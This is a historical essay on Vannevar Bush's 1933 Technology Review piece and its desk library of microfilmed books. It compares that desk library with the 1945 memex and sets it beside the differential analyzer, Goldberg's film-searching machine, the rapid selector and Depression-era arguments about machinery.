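# Vannevar Bush's "The Inscrutable 'Thirties" (1933) and Its Picture of Future Machines

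## Bush's work and the technology of reading machines by 1933

The American engineer Vannevar Bush published the essay "The Inscrutable 'Thirties" in 1933 in *Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In it he imagined future machines, including one for storing and consulting a library of books at a desk. He is better known for the memex, a similar idea he published in 1945. The memex was a desk, never built, that would hold a person's books and records on microfilm, with stored links between them.

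Bush, a minister's son born near Boston in 1890, took his first degrees at Tufts College in 1913 and a doctorate in engineering in 1916, after one year of study. According to Wiesner's *Vannevar Bush* (1979), he joined MIT in 1919 as associate professor of power transmission and was also involved in the radio-tube business that became Raytheon. By 1932 he was MIT's vice-president and dean of engineering. In January 1933 he was writing about how to teach engineers, and complained that examinations loaded students' memories with "data which any reasonable practicing engineer would keep in notes or a handbook". He did not become the wartime head of American military research until 1940.

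### The differential analyzer

Bush's reputation in 1933 rested largely on calculating machines. Electrical companies in the 1920s were building long power lines and needed to predict how a line would behave when a voltage was suddenly applied. Engineers could write the equations but had great trouble solving them. According to Owens's *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer*, they normally multiplied figures from tables, plotted the products by hand, traced the area under each curve with a measuring instrument, and combined the results into a new curve. In 1925 Bush asked a graduate student, Herbert Stewart, to devise a machine that would record the areas. Stewart used an ordinary watt-hour meter, which measures electricity consumption. Another student, Harold Hazen, added a mechanical unit, and in 1927 the *New York Times* put an early model on its front page as a "Thinking Machine".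 Its successor, the differential analyzer, went into service around 1930 and did all its main operations mechanically.

The central part is the integrator. A steel disc lies flat and turns, and a small wheel stands on it, edge down, so that the disc drives the wheel by friction. At the centre of the disc the wheel does not turn at all. Further out, the surface passes under it faster and the wheel turns faster, in exact proportion to its distance from the centre. The wheel's total rotation therefore adds up the distance setting over every bit of the disc's turning, which is what mathematicians call an integral. Bush (1931), in *The Differential Analyzer*, gave the relation as

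32u = ∫ v dw

where w counts the turns of the shaft that drives the disc, v the turns of the shaft that slides the disc sideways under the wheel, and u the turns that come out.

A car that speeds up steadily from rest to 32 metres per second over 40 seconds provides a simple example. One turn of w stands for a second, and one turn of v for a metre per second. While the disc shaft makes its 40 turns, the sliding shaft moves steadily from 0 to 32, so the wheel starts motionless at the centre and speeds up. The average setting is 16, so the integral is 16 × 40 = 640, and the wheel makes 640 ÷ 32 = 20 turns. Each turn stands for 32 metres, so the car has gone 640 metres. If the driver braked and accelerated irregularly, the arithmetic would be tedious, but the wheel would add up the distance in the same way.

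One integrator can only add up a quantity that somebody already knows. In a differential equation, which ties a quantity to its own rate of change, the quantity is the unknown. Bush got round this by connecting outputs back to inputs. One of his examples is a body thrown straight up, with air resistance proportional to its speed:

d²x/dt² + k(dx/dt) + g = 0

Here x is height, t is time, g is gravity and k is the strength of the resistance. Rearranging the equation gives the speed as minus the integral of (k × speed + g) over time. The output shaft of one integrator represents speed. Gears multiply its rotation by k, the operator sets the value of g, and the sum is fed back to position the disc of the same integrator. A second integrator turns speed into height. The operator sets both discs to their starting values and switches on a motor that drives the time shaft. All the other shafts then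 move as the equation requires, and two pens draw height and speed against time.

The difficulty was mostly mechanical, because even a small load on the wheel made it slip and spoiled the result. Bush used a torque amplifier developed by C. W. Nieman of Bethlehem Steel, in which cords (at first silk fishing line) wrapped around spinning drums work like a ship's winch, so that a weak turn of the wheel controls a strong turn of the output shaft. The finished machine had six integrators. It took a few hours to set up and then about ten minutes to produce a typical solution, and the individual units were accurate to about one part in a thousand. In one test, Bush had the machine draw a circle ten inches across, run for an hour with the pencil raised, and then draw the circle again, and the two radii differed by about one per cent.

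Bush credited the seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz with the ambition of giving to machines "those parts of the processes of thought which are inherently mechanical and repetitive". The differential analyzer showed that this could be done for one narrow kind of thought, and done well enough that physicists wanted to use it. People still had to choose the equation and plan the gearing, and where a term followed an irregular curve, an operator turned a crank to keep a pointer on the line. Owens reports that one study of cosmic rays in the earth's magnetic field occupied five staff members and eighteen students for thirty weeks. Bush thought people could also learn mathematics by working with the machine. He liked to recall a mechanic who had helped build it and could often tell a professor what had gone wrong with a problem, despite never having formally studied calculus.

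By 1933 Bush was planning a larger analyzer. In April he described it to Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation as a machine that would switch between problems like an automatic telephone exchange. In a letter to Weaver that January, he had used the phrase "to dream in rather a definite way", which fairly describes his habit.

None of this had much to do with books, since the analyzer took curves as input and produced curves as output. Buckland (1992), in *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, and Vannevar Bush's Memex*, points out that even the 1945 memex article drew its technology from photography and had nothing to do with the analog computers Bush had worked on. An engineer who wanted to put a library in a desk in 1933 would also have turned to photography.

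### Microfilm and Fiske's reader

Microfilm carries greatly reduced photographs of pages, which a reader projects at a legible size. The idea was already old by 1933. Smithsonian Magazine's *The iPad of 1935* dates the first patent, by René Dagron, to 1859, and Buckland traces the proposal to copy documents this way to 1853. Banks adopted microfilm in the 1920s because filming cancelled cheques saved space and helped combat fraud. Librarians and bibliographers were more ambitious. Two Belgians, Paul Otlet and Robert Goldschmidt, proposed a portable microfilm library in 1925, and by the early 1930s specialists knew of a workstation by Georges Sebille that would store 300,000 pages, or about a thousand 300-page books, on twelve wide rolls of film. Film could hold far more than that. A microfilm demonstrated at a congress in 1925 was fine enough to fit the text of the Bible fifty times on one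 square inch.

Microfilm readers for the home came more slowly. In April 1935, *Everyday Science and Mechanics* still presented an armchair microfilm projector as a novelty.

Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske of the US Navy designed a reading machine that used no projector. His patent, *Reading machine* (Fiske, 1922), describes a holder in which rollers draw a tape of microscopic print flat beneath a magnifying lens. *Stretching the Five-Foot Shelf* (Winters, 1922), an article in *Scientific American*, described a version that fitted in a coat pocket. The user held a tiny lens to the eye and moved it up and down a column of text with a small roller. The text was ordinary typescript, photographically reduced to a hundredth of its original area. *Reading by Microscope*, a 1926 newspaper report, gave the example of Mark Twain's *Innocents Abroad*, with 93,000 words in a pamphlet of thirteen pages,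 each about four inches by six, or some 7,000 words a page.

*Popular Mechanics* showed the reading machine again in March 1932, with a 100,000-word novel on a strip of paper about the size of a newspaper column. The bookseller Ptak noticed that the article dealt only with this one book and didn't discuss carrying, searching or arranging a whole library. Searching hardly matters for a novel, which people read from the beginning, but a bank had to find single cheques among thousands filmed on a roll in the order they came in. Punched cards could serve as an index, but card readers managed only about 150 cards a minute, and the right card gave only the document's place on the film.

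### Goldberg's machine

By 1927 Emanuel Goldberg, a Moscow-born photographic chemist who ran the camera maker Zeiss Ikon in Dresden, had worked out how to search filmed records with a photocell, a device that turns light into electric current. He put the index on the film beside the records, where the photocell could detect it. He applied for a German patent in April 1927 and a year later for an American one, which the US Patent Office issued on 29 December 1931.

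Goldberg's *Statistical machine* explains the process with the sales records of an imaginary firm. A clerk types each sale on one line, with letters for the country, a number for the client, the quantity, two letters for the type of machine and the sum of money. A camera then photographs the lines at reduced size on a strip of film, where the characters appear dark on a clear background. The task in the example is to find how many machines of type MN went to the country GE.

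To search the film for lines with GE and MN in particular positions, the operator makes a "search plate", a photographic negative that is dark except for those letters, which are clear and in the same positions. A lamp projects the lines of the film onto the plate one after another, and a lens directs any light that gets through to the photocell. When a line has GE and MN in the right places, its dark letters exactly cover the clear letters of the plate and no light passes. Any other line lets some light through.

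| Line | Market | Client | Quantity | Machine | Amount | Light at the photocell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GE | 145 | 2 | MN | 447,20 | none |
| 2 | GE | 145 | 5 | PR | 17,00 | some |
| 3 | GA | 347 | 8 | MN | 236,60 | some |
| 4 | HL | 285 | 3 | PR | 17,00 | some |
| 5 | AB | 164 | 2 | FD | 3,00 | some |
| 6 | GE | 432 | 1 | MN | 223,60 | none |

Darkness therefore signals a match. When the current from the photocell drops to zero, a relay advances a counter and opens a shutter. Behind the shutter is a photographic plate, which receives part of the light from the film through a half-silvered mirror, so the machine copies each matching line as it finds it. In the example the counter stops at two, which is the number of sales. To get the number of machines, someone has to read the two copied lines and add 2 and 1.

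Goldberg noted that a person could replace the photocell and watch for the darkness, at about five changes a second, if low cost mattered more than speed. Buckland (1995), in *Zeiss Ikon's "Statistical Machine"*, explains that for film holding pictures of whole documents, Goldberg used patterns of opaque dots beside or beneath each picture. In one variant, the user could dial a code number as on a telephone. Every version ran through the entire film and could find only what someone had encoded when filming.

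Goldberg demonstrated a working version of his machine at a photographic congress in Dresden in August 1931 and at the Royal Photographic Society in London that October. Zeiss Ikon never turned it into a product. In 1933 Nazis kidnapped Goldberg from the company's offices, and he left Germany after his release.

### Whether Bush knew of it

Between 1938 and 1940 Bush's team at MIT built a similar machine, the rapid selector, and historians have wondered whether he owed it to Goldberg. In *Emanuel Goldberg*, Mark Bernstein (2006) wrote that Bush received documents in 1938 that mentioned Goldberg's machine, but might not have read them or seen their importance. In *A Logic Named Joe*, Bernstein later wrote without qualification that Bush knew Goldberg's work, but gave neither evidence nor a date. Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded*, by contrast, describes Bush as "seemingly" unaware of the 1931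 patent. That judgement also concerns the rapid selector, so it doesn't settle whether Bush knew of Goldberg's work by 1933.

Buckland's evidence is the fullest, and it shows that others knew of Goldberg's work by 1933. Two scientists from Eastman Kodak's laboratories attended the Dresden congress and were friends of Goldberg's, and IBM took a licence on the American patent as soon as it appeared. Goldberg's congress paper was published in English in 1932, but an American engineer could have learned very little from its title, "Method of Photographic Registration". The magazine *Electronics* listed the patent that year with a one-line summary about sorting with a light beam and phototube. Bush could have seen any of this, but Buckland cites no evidence that he did.

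The documents most closely connected to Bush date from 1937 and 1938. He sat on a National Research Council committee that commissioned a report on microfilm equipment. The report described photocell selection by another American inventor, Merle Gould, but did not mention Goldberg. In 1938, a bibliography in the first issue of an American journal on document copying listed Goldberg's paper. Kodak helped pay for the rapid selector, so Bush could also have heard of Goldberg's work through the company.

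Buckland nevertheless thinks Bush did not know the details of Goldberg's machine in 1938–40. Russell Coile, a research assistant on Bush's project, remembered no talk of Goldberg. Ralph Shaw, the librarian who worked with a later version of Bush's machine, told Goldberg in 1949 that he had never heard of Goldberg's earlier machine. The best of the three arguments is the difference in design. Goldberg needed one photocell, which detected darkness, while Bush's team used a bank of them to detect light in exactly the right places, which was harder. Engineers who had studied Goldberg's method would probably have copied it. Buckland does suspect that the general idea of a photocell selector had reached Bush in some vague form, but he says this is speculation.

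Buckland reports that Bush's patent examiner cited Goldberg's Zeiss Ikon machine as prior art, an earlier invention that limits what a new patent can claim, but does not say when. The patent record for Goldberg's machine lists Bush's "Electronic comparator", filed in 1946 and issued in 1959, among the later patents that cite it. This is good evidence of a connection after the war, but it doesn't show that there was one in 1933.

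Bush was already familiar with photocells by 1933. His 1931 paper lists them among the devices Leibniz had lacked, and his own department had built a calculating instrument around one. He also would not have needed Goldberg's work to imagine a desk full of miniature books, since banks used film copies of documents every day and *Popular Mechanics* had just shown its readers a novel on a strip of paper.

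## What the 1933 essay describes

James Nyce and Paul Kahn reprinted Bush's 1933 essay in 1991, on pages 67 to 80 of *From Memex to Hypertext*, a book about the memex and its influence. An Italian edition followed in 1992. Hypertext is text with links that a reader can follow, as on the web. Because the book is about the memex, anyone who first reads the essay there is already looking for an early version of it.

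A second reprint may exist under another name. Zachary's *The Essential Writings of Vannevar Bush* (2022) includes a 1933 piece called "The Inscrutable Past". It runs to at most four pages, while the essay fills fourteen in Nyce and Kahn's book. It is probably a shortened version of the same essay, since the year matches, the titles are nearly the same, and Zachary also used only an excerpt from Bush's 1945 memex article, "As We May Think". If the two are the same, the essay probably came out early in 1933, because Zachary arranged the selections by date and put this one before Bush's letters to Warren Weaver from that year.

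Bush called the 1930s "inscrutable" in 1933, when most of the decade had not happened yet. The word would be more natural for a historian who looks back and can't understand how people lived. Taken with "The Inscrutable Past", it suggests that Bush wrote about his own time as if from a later date. This would fit Zachary's description of him as "gazing in one instant forward and backward in the next".

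A writer who looks back from an imagined future can make predictions by complaining about their own time. To use an example that isn't Bush's, the writer might laugh at a bank clerk of 1933 who has to wind through a whole roll of film to find one cheque. The joke only works if clerks no longer have to do this, so the writer has predicted a machine that finds the cheque, without having to explain how it works or when it was built. This method draws attention to a nuisance that people have stopped noticing, but does little to show that a remedy is practical.

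The imagined narrator can also make Bush's own opinions hard to identify, because the narrator may exaggerate. Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush’s Memex*, quotes the essay's remarks on the public's poor grasp of technology and takes them as Bush's own view. They may well be, but that is less certain if the essay is partly satire.

The desk library is the machine in the essay that matters most for the history of the memex. Barnet cites the essay as an example of Bush's enthusiasm for microfilm, which many people in the 1930s expected to make information available everywhere. A library of this kind has to store pages, bring up the one the user wants and show it at a readable size, none of which requires reasoning about what is on the page. In this respect it is more modest than the differential analyzer, which worked out answers its operators did not already have.

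Bush's best-known figures for miniature libraries come from his 1945 article, which describes reducing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the size of a matchbox and fitting a million volumes into one end of a desk. The same article is the source of the small camera worn on the forehead and of the desk that Barnet and Tofts describe in *Too Dimensional*, which has two slanting screens and a keyboard on which the user taps a book's code to bring up its title page. None of these details is evidence of what Bush had in mind in 1933. Sebille's microfilm workstation is a better guide to what an engineer could have imagined then.

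Historians disagree about how closely the essay is related to the later article. Barnet and Tofts count it as the first of four versions, followed by those of 1939, 1945 and 1967. They write that Bush began every version with the difficulty of coping with the growing mass of human records, then criticised how people organised them. If so, the 1933 essay argued against conventional indexing and also described a machine for reading books.

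Barnet and Tofts appear to be mistaken in counting 1933 among the versions. They write that a passage contrasting indexing with the way the mind works appeared word for word in all versions, yet they date that passage only to 1939, 1945 and 1967. Barnet, who relies on the same observation by Nyce and Kahn, lists only those three versions. It seems safer to treat "The Inscrutable 'Thirties" as a separate essay that describes a related machine.

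The date of the 1933 essay bears on where the memex came from. Buckland presumes that the rapid selector was the stimulus for "As We May Think". It may have been, but Bush can't have got the idea of a library in a desk from the selector, because he published that idea five years before the project began. According to Barnet, Bush wrote in a 1967 essay and a 1970 memoir that he had started work on the memex in the early 1930s. The 1933 essay gives this claim some support, at least for the part of the memex that stored and displayed books. That support matters because people often misdate their ideas after more than thirty years, and inventors have an obvious reason to date them early.

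## How much of the memex was already there

The claim that the 1933 essay anticipated the memex can mean that Bush already saw the same need, had the same hardware in mind, or wanted to organise books by links between them. The evidence is strongest for the hardware.

### The desk in 1933 and in 1945

The most useful description of the 1933 device is a very short one in Zachary's biography *Endless Frontier*. Brian Berg quoted the passage when Geoghegan (2020), in *Bush's rapid selector*, asked fellow historians of computing for pictures of the selector. It describes a *Technology Review* article in which Bush looked back from the future on the crude technology of the 1930s and outlined a device in a desk drawer that "would store and reproduce on a screen thousands of books". Berg had no date for the article, but the magazine, form and period all match "The Inscrutable 'Thirties".

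*As We May Think* describes the 1945 desk in far more detail. Once a book is on the screen, pushing a lever to the right turns the pages one at a time, slowly enough for a glance at each. Pushing it further skips ten pages at a time, then a hundred, and pushing it to the left goes backwards. The desk can project several items at once, so the user can keep one in view while looking up another. To add a letter or a handwritten note, the user lays it on a transparent plate on top of the desk and presses a lever, and the memex photographs it onto the next blank piece of film.

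| Feature | Desk library, 1933 | Memex, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | thousands of books in a desk drawer | a million volumes in one end of a desk |
| Display | a screen | slanting screens with several projection positions |
| Calling up by key | no evidence | a code for each book, and levers for turning pages |
| Adding notes | no evidence | photographs of papers, and marginal notes with a stylus |
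| Association | no evidence | a permanent link between any two items |
| Trails | no evidence | named sequences of links, with side trails |
| Sharing | no evidence | a copy of a trail for a friend's memex |

A one-sentence summary could easily omit a keyboard or a stylus, so their absence is weak evidence that the 1933 essay lacked them. The absence of association is stronger evidence, because Nyce and Kahn traced the passage on indexing and the mind through Bush's later versions and would have had good reason to mention a similar argument if the 1933 essay had made one.

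After describing the memex's film, screens, keyboard and notes, Bush wrote that all this was "conventional", apart from some improvement of existing gadgets. He then called the linking of items by association "the essential feature of the memex". By his own standard, the 1933 device was an early version of the conventional part.

The needs behind the two designs are harder to compare. In 1945 Bush complained that researchers had no time to grasp, let alone remember, what thousands of others were publishing. His example was Mendel's work on heredity, which went unnoticed for a generation because it did not reach the few people who could have extended it. Shrinking the books would not have helped Mendel, and Bush wrote that compression alone was not enough. A drawer holding thousands of books solves the simpler problem of keeping them within reach. Bush may also have worried about the amount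 of research in 1933, but the desk library isn't evidence that he did.

### Thousands of books and a million

Bush assumed in 1945 that film would one day reduce a page 100 times in both height and width, which shrinks its area by 100 × 100 = 10,000. If the film is as thick as paper, a million volumes take up the space of

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 volumes

or about three metres of shelf, which would fit in one end of a large desk. Strictly the answer should be 200 volumes, because a sheet of paper carries print on both sides and film on only one, but Bush expected to use thinner film. He also wrote that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the memex. At 300 pages a volume, a million volumes would take 60,000 days, or about 164 years, so he was probably thinking of thicker books or a larger store.

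Bush wrote that microfilm in 1945 could reduce a page by a factor of 20, or 400 by area, without losing clarity. At that reduction, a million volumes would take up the space of 2,500, far too much for a desk. If the "thousands" of books in the 1933 desk were 5,000, they would take up the space of only about thirteen. Even with Fiske's reading machine, which reduced the area of a page a hundredfold, they would take up the space of fifty and might fit in a deep drawer. The 1933 device therefore needed no great advance in film, while the memex needed film 25 times as dense as what Bush considered practical when he published it. "Thousands" may be Zachary's rounding, but it would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more for the two desks to hold the same number of books.

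### One search done both ways

Bush blamed the difficulty of finding things on indexing. A library files each item by letter or number, in only one place unless it keeps duplicates, and the reader finds it by working down from class to subclass. To find the next item, the reader has to leave that path and start again. Bush thought the mind jumps straight from one item to another that the first suggests.

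Bush's example is a person who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades. In a library (the classes here are invented for illustration), the reader might work down through history, the Middle Ages and the Crusades to a book with a useful page on bows. The elasticity of the materials was important, but no book on the Crusades explains that, so the reader goes back to the top and works down through science, physics and mechanics to a textbook on elasticity, then does the same for a table of physical constants. Anyone who asks the same question a year later has to repeat the whole search.

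The first search in a memex isn't very different, because the reader still has to pick out the relevant items from dozens of books and articles. The reader can, however, join them together:

- The reader types a name for the trail and projects two items side by side, say an encyclopedia article and a page of history. Each has blank code spaces at the bottom.
- The reader taps one key. The name appears in a code space on both items, and next to it the memex records a pattern of dots that a photocell can read. The dots on each item give the index number of the other.
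- From then on, when either item is on the screen, a button under the code space brings up the other.

The reader continues in this way, adding a side trail to the textbook on elasticity and the table of constants, and a page of handwritten analysis. Several years later, a friend remarks on how people resist innovations. The reader remembers that the Europeans never adopted the Turkish bow, types the trail's name and runs through it with a lever. The reader photographs the whole trail and gives the copy to the friend, who puts it into another memex.

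Association therefore saves work only after somebody has made the links. Bush expected people to buy encyclopedias with trails already in them, and imagined a new profession of "trail blazers" who would make trails for others.

Buckland thinks this was unfair to indexes, which also bring related material together, and argues that a trail is just another index term. A reader who marks twenty documents "Turkish bow" does what a librarian does with a subject heading, except that the reader judges each document's relevance to a private question. People make such judgements inconsistently and change them as they learn, so a trail would soon be out of date and of limited use to anyone else. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", took almost the opposite view in *As We Will Think* (1972). He held that Bush had rejected indexing in favour of a new kind of interwoven document, and that this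 had little to do with information retrieval as people then practised it.

Nelson's "rejected" is too strong, because the memex has an ordinary index of codes for books and every link works by storing an index number. Buckland's comparison is also incomplete, because a subject heading gives the reader a set of documents, while a trail also has an order, side branches and its maker's comments. Buckland's point about trails going out of date is harder to answer, though Bush later dealt with part of it. Barnet reports that in Bush's last versions, unused trails faded and the machine could extend trails by observing its owner's habits.

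### When Bush added each part

The first known step after 1933 is a 1937 letter to Warren Weaver in which, according to Nyce and Kahn, Bush described a device like the memex. In the same year he proposed a machine that would search reels of coded microfilm at high speed and copy selected frames, and he wanted to try it in a library. Bush may have had the idea of association by then. Barnet writes that the memex of this period would find items by association instead of by number, but quotes nothing from the letter to support this.

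Firm evidence dates from 1939, when Bush wrote "Mechanization and the Record", the first text with the passage on indexing and the mind. Barnet credits the 1945 design with introducing trails. But Bush already refers to a "web of trails" in the brain in the 1939 passage, so he may also have thought of trails in a machine before 1945.

Sources disagree about whether the 1939 text ever appeared in print. Monoskop, an online reference site, lists it as an article in *Fortune* and the first published description of the memex. Barnet also calls it a description "in print", but cites a manuscript among Bush's papers in the Library of Congress. Buckland says Bush wrote "As We May Think" in 1939 and published it in 1945. He cites Nyce and Kahn's *Innovation, pragmaticism, and technological continuity* (1989), which uses both Bush's published and unpublished writings on the memex.

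It is much more likely that the text stayed in manuscript. Monoskop gives issue and page numbers for the 1945 magazine printings but neither for *Fortune*, and a historian who could cite a magazine article would be unlikely to cite a box in an archive instead. Perhaps Bush offered the piece to *Fortune*, which would explain why the magazine's name is attached to it. If the text did stay in manuscript, the public first read about the memex in July 1945, about six years after Bush had written most of the argument.

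These dates make Bush's later statement that he began the memex in the early 1930s half right. He had the desk by 1933, but there is no evidence that he had the links until 1937 at the earliest. History of Information says he began to develop the memex in 1938, which is too late if Nyce and Kahn dated the letter to Weaver correctly. The Electronic Labyrinth, a website about hypertext, says he was working on a machine for rapid selection from microfilm at about the time he became dean in 1932. That would put the selector before the essay, but it doesn't fit well with a proposal written in 1937 and funding that arrived in 1938. Bush may have remembered one continuous line of thought and dated all of it to when the oldest part began.

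### Otlet and Wells

Others before Bush wanted machines that would connect pieces of information. In 1934 Paul Otlet, the Belgian who had proposed a portable microfilm library, listed what a set of linked machines should do. In Buckland's translation, the machines would turn speech into text, classify, store and retrieve documents, and give each piece of information its own identity and its relationships with all the others. Otlet called the result a "mechanical and collective brain". He also expected people to read library books at home by television. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a world encyclopaedia on microfilm, which he called a "complete planetary memory for all mankind".

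Otlet and Wells wanted a store of knowledge that everybody would share. The memex belonged to one person and held that person's books, letters and notes, and its owner could share a trail only by copying it. Bawden mentions Veith's view that Bush foresaw the iPod and personal information management more than digital libraries or the web. That view fits the desk drawer of 1933 even better, since nothing suggests that its owner could share anything.

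### The rapid selector

The nearest Bush came to building any of this was the rapid selector. Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register Company each contributed $10,000, and his team had two years to produce a machine that could pick business records out of rolls of microfilm. Barnet gives the planned speed as six feet of film a second, enough to test 60,000 items a minute. A search through a million items would take

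1,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 17 minutes

When the photocells detected a match, a lamp developed by Bush's colleague Harold Edgerton flashed for a millionth of a second, so the machine could copy the frame without stopping the film. The film moved less than two thousandths of a millimetre in that time, too little to blur the copy.

Seventeen minutes is fast for a search of a million records, but far too slow for a memex, whose user presses a button and expects the next item at once. In 1945 Bush contrasted machines that examine every item in turn with the automatic telephone exchange, which uses the first digit to choose a large group of lines, the second to choose a smaller group within it, and so on, so six digits can reach one line in a million. The memex would have needed something similar for film, and Bush said little about how a desk could move the right piece of film into place. The exchange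 also works down from class to subclass, the method Bush disliked in libraries, but a machine does the work.

The selector had trouble with both its film and its codes. According to Barnet, microfilm warps when it is hot and distorts under tension, and at such speeds the engineers could not line it up accurately enough to detect matches. John Howard, who managed the project, had to tell the Navy that the machine would not work. Because companies sponsored the selector, this part of Barnet's account may confuse it with the Comparator, a machine Bush designed for Navy codebreakers to count matching letters in two messages. Burke's *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document* describes the 1938 Comparator as unreliable. Film was a problem there too, and Bush's team replaced it with punched paper tape, which held only a twentieth as much and also broke down.

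Barnet also quotes Burke's judgement that the team was too fascinated by the film's speed to pay much attention to coding. The consequences are easier to see in a later version, which Engineering Research Associates in Minnesota completed in January 1949 with help from former members of the team. It scanned more than 10,000 frames a minute. Each frame held an abstract with up to six subject codes, so its makers put its speed at 60,000 subjects a minute, but scanning a million abstracts would still have taken about 100 minutes. Roberto Busa, a priest who wanted to compile a concordance by machine, watched it that November. In his account, quoted by History of Information, he admired its "whirlwind" speed but decided against using it, partly because someone would first have had to turn the entire text into numerical codes by hand.

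The selector did not fit in a desk either. Burke, quoted by Geoghegan, writes that the 1940 machine filled a rack seven feet high, with the electronics in another cabinet. The typewriter for preparing the abstracts was the size of a desk.

### How much influence Bush had

Burke (1992), in *The other Memex*, concludes from this history that Bush had much less to do with modern information science and technology than people have thought. The Comparator and the selector were the closest he came to building the memex, and neither succeeded. Buckland adds that authors often cite "As We May Think" without much substance, as a convenient and respectable starting point.

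Burke is convincing about the machines, but Bush could also influence people by writing. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wrote to Bush in 1962 that the 1945 article had influenced him. In a 1999 interview with Barnet, he said he had been inspired by Bush's idea that people and machines would develop together. The letter is better evidence because Engelbart wrote it while he was still working out his own ideas. Bush developed the idea of mutual change most fully in the late 1950s, but a trace of it appears in the 1945 article, where he suggests that people might alter their language so that a machine could type what they said. There is no sign that the desk drawer Bush described in 1933 influenced Engelbart or anyone else who went on to build such systems.

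## Machines, the Depression and who should judge the future

Bush published his essay when millions of Americans were out of work and many people blamed machines. Technocracy, a movement around Howard Scott that the press covered heavily in the winter of 1932–33, made the most radical form of this complaint. Scott and his followers held that engineers had worked out how to produce enough goods, but that businesses, which produced for profit, had failed to distribute them. They expected waste and growing unemployment to bring down the "price system". Scott proposed a currency based on energy. Much of the movement's philosophy came from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who contrasted the matter-of-fact thinking of science and technology with the habits of business and politics.

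In *Hanover Browsing*, a book column in Dartmouth College's alumni magazine, Bowen (1933) checked some of Scott's claims against the report of President Hoover's committee on social trends. He found that the trends were real but would have cut many of the figures by half or more. He also thought that Scott knew too little economics and history, and that the technocrats underestimated how well the existing system could recover. Engineers' own organisations rejected the movement, to judge by the title of Science News' *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (28 January 1933).

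Dugald Jackson, the head of MIT's electrical engineering department, defended machinery in *Technology Review* that March. In the excerpt the magazine reprinted as *The End of Drudgery* (2015), he wrote that the working week had fallen from 84 or even 90 hours in the early factories to 48, 44 or even 40. He added that the share of Americans aged ten and over in paid occupations had stayed within six or seven per cent of its average from 1880 to 1930. Machines had moved people into trade, transport and clerical work without reducing the proportion who worked.

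Jackson's employment figures are good evidence against the idea that fifty years of mechanisation had steadily destroyed work, but they are little help in judging the Depression because they stop in 1930. Unions and labour laws had also reduced working hours, so the reduction was not due to machinery alone. Jackson admitted that older and less skilled workers were likely to lose their jobs permanently. He wanted firms to replace people with a machine only if it raised earnings enough to pay a reasonable contribution towards restoring those workers' standard of living. For example, if a machine earned a firm an extra $1,000 a year and put ten people out of work, the extra earnings would cover at most $100 a year for each of them, and the firm should probably not install it.

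Bush worked with Jackson at MIT and wrote for the same magazine, but that doesn't mean he agreed with him. His own writings of the time deal more with invention than with compensation. The title of one 1934 piece in Zachary's collection, "Stimulation of New Products and New Industries by the Depression", presents the slump as a spur to inventors. The American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry *Vannevar Bush papers, 1934-1938* lists him as a member of a National Research Council committee on how the patent system affected new industries. Both suggest that he looked to new industries for recovery, but neither is evidence of what he thought anyone owed to displaced workers.

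### Mental drudgery

Bush was more explicit about which parts of thinking a machine should take over when he lectured on calculating instruments of every kind to the American Mathematical Society in St Louis in January 1936. In the published lecture, *Instrumental Analysis*, Bush (1936) complained that people who used punched-card machines still had to carry the cards from one machine to another and wait for each step to finish. He proposed a master card that would specify the whole sequence of operations. A person would supply the data and say what to do with them, leaving everything else, "as it should be, to the machine".

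Bush expected mathematicians with good machines to spend less effort on solving equations and more on formulating them and interpreting the results. Bush (1945) extended the idea to logic in general, describing the choice of data and process as the creative part of reasoning and the manipulation that followed as repetitive and suited to a machine. For example, someone calculating insurance premiums has to decide which deaths to count, which ages to group together and which formula to apply. After that come thousands of multiplications, and anyone who follows the rules correctly will get the same answers.

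One difficulty is that different people often do the drudgery and the thinking. Barnet notes that "computer" used to mean a member of a large group, mostly women, who worked through equations by hand. A machine that took over their calculations would free the mathematician who had set the problem, but the computers might lose their jobs. Bush's distinction explains why the mathematician should welcome the machine, but it doesn't answer the complaint people were making about machinery in 1933.

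Bush's own history of mathematics also makes the line between routine and creative work less clear. He said that the place-value system and the zero both came from the abacus. Its beads sat on parallel rods, which suggested that a digit's position could give its value, and an empty rod needed a symbol. Learned mathematicians missed both ideas, he said, because they thought the abacus beneath them, while merchants used it every day. If he was right, two of the most important ideas in arithmetic came from people doing routine sums, and someone who leaves all such work to a machine may lose the chance to notice similar ideas. Bush partly allowed for this, since he thought instruments could suggest ideas as well as save labour, and he wanted mathematicians to take more interest in how the machines worked.

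### Whether forecasting belongs to engineers

The 1933 essay also raises the question of who can say which machines are coming. Barnet quotes Bush's remark that the public has "so little true discrimination" about technology and tends to picture scientific triumphs as accomplished facts "even as they are being hatched in the laboratory". She applies these remarks to politicians too. From them, and from Nyce and Kahn's commentary, she draws an argument that runs roughly as follows:

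1. To forecast technology, a person must be able to tell the possible from the "virtually impossible".
2. Only people who work closely with machines can do this.
3. Engineers should therefore be the ones to predict the future of technology, and also to control it.

The quoted remarks support much less than this. In them, Bush accuses the public of believing in inventions too early, which is a reasonable complaint about newspaper readers in any decade. People who make this mistake might still learn to judge better, and engineers might make other mistakes. The word "only" appears in Barnet's account of what Bush believed, but not in the words she quotes from his essay.

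The remarks may also be partly satire. Landow (1992), reviewing Nyce and Kahn's book in *From Memex to Hypertext*, notes that they discuss the memex alongside speculative scientific fiction about utopias. If the 1933 essay's narrator, looking back from the future, treats the desk library as an ordinary object, then Bush was presenting an unbuilt machine as an accomplished fact, perhaps as a joke, since he mocked the public for doing the same. Still, the remarks probably exaggerate an opinion he really held, because four years later he argued in his own voice that the country was making too little use of what engineers thought.

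A good forecast requires more than knowing what is possible, for reasons Bush explained in 1936. Engineers might spend thousands of dollars perfecting a relay that a factory could then make for a few cents, but only if somebody wanted hundreds of thousands of them. Businesses bought machines for arithmetic and saw no need for anything more advanced. A useful research instrument might never appear because only a few laboratories would buy it. Goldberg's machine for searching film had never become a product either. A forecaster has to know about customers and costs as well as mechanisms, and engineers aren't the only people who know about customers and costs.

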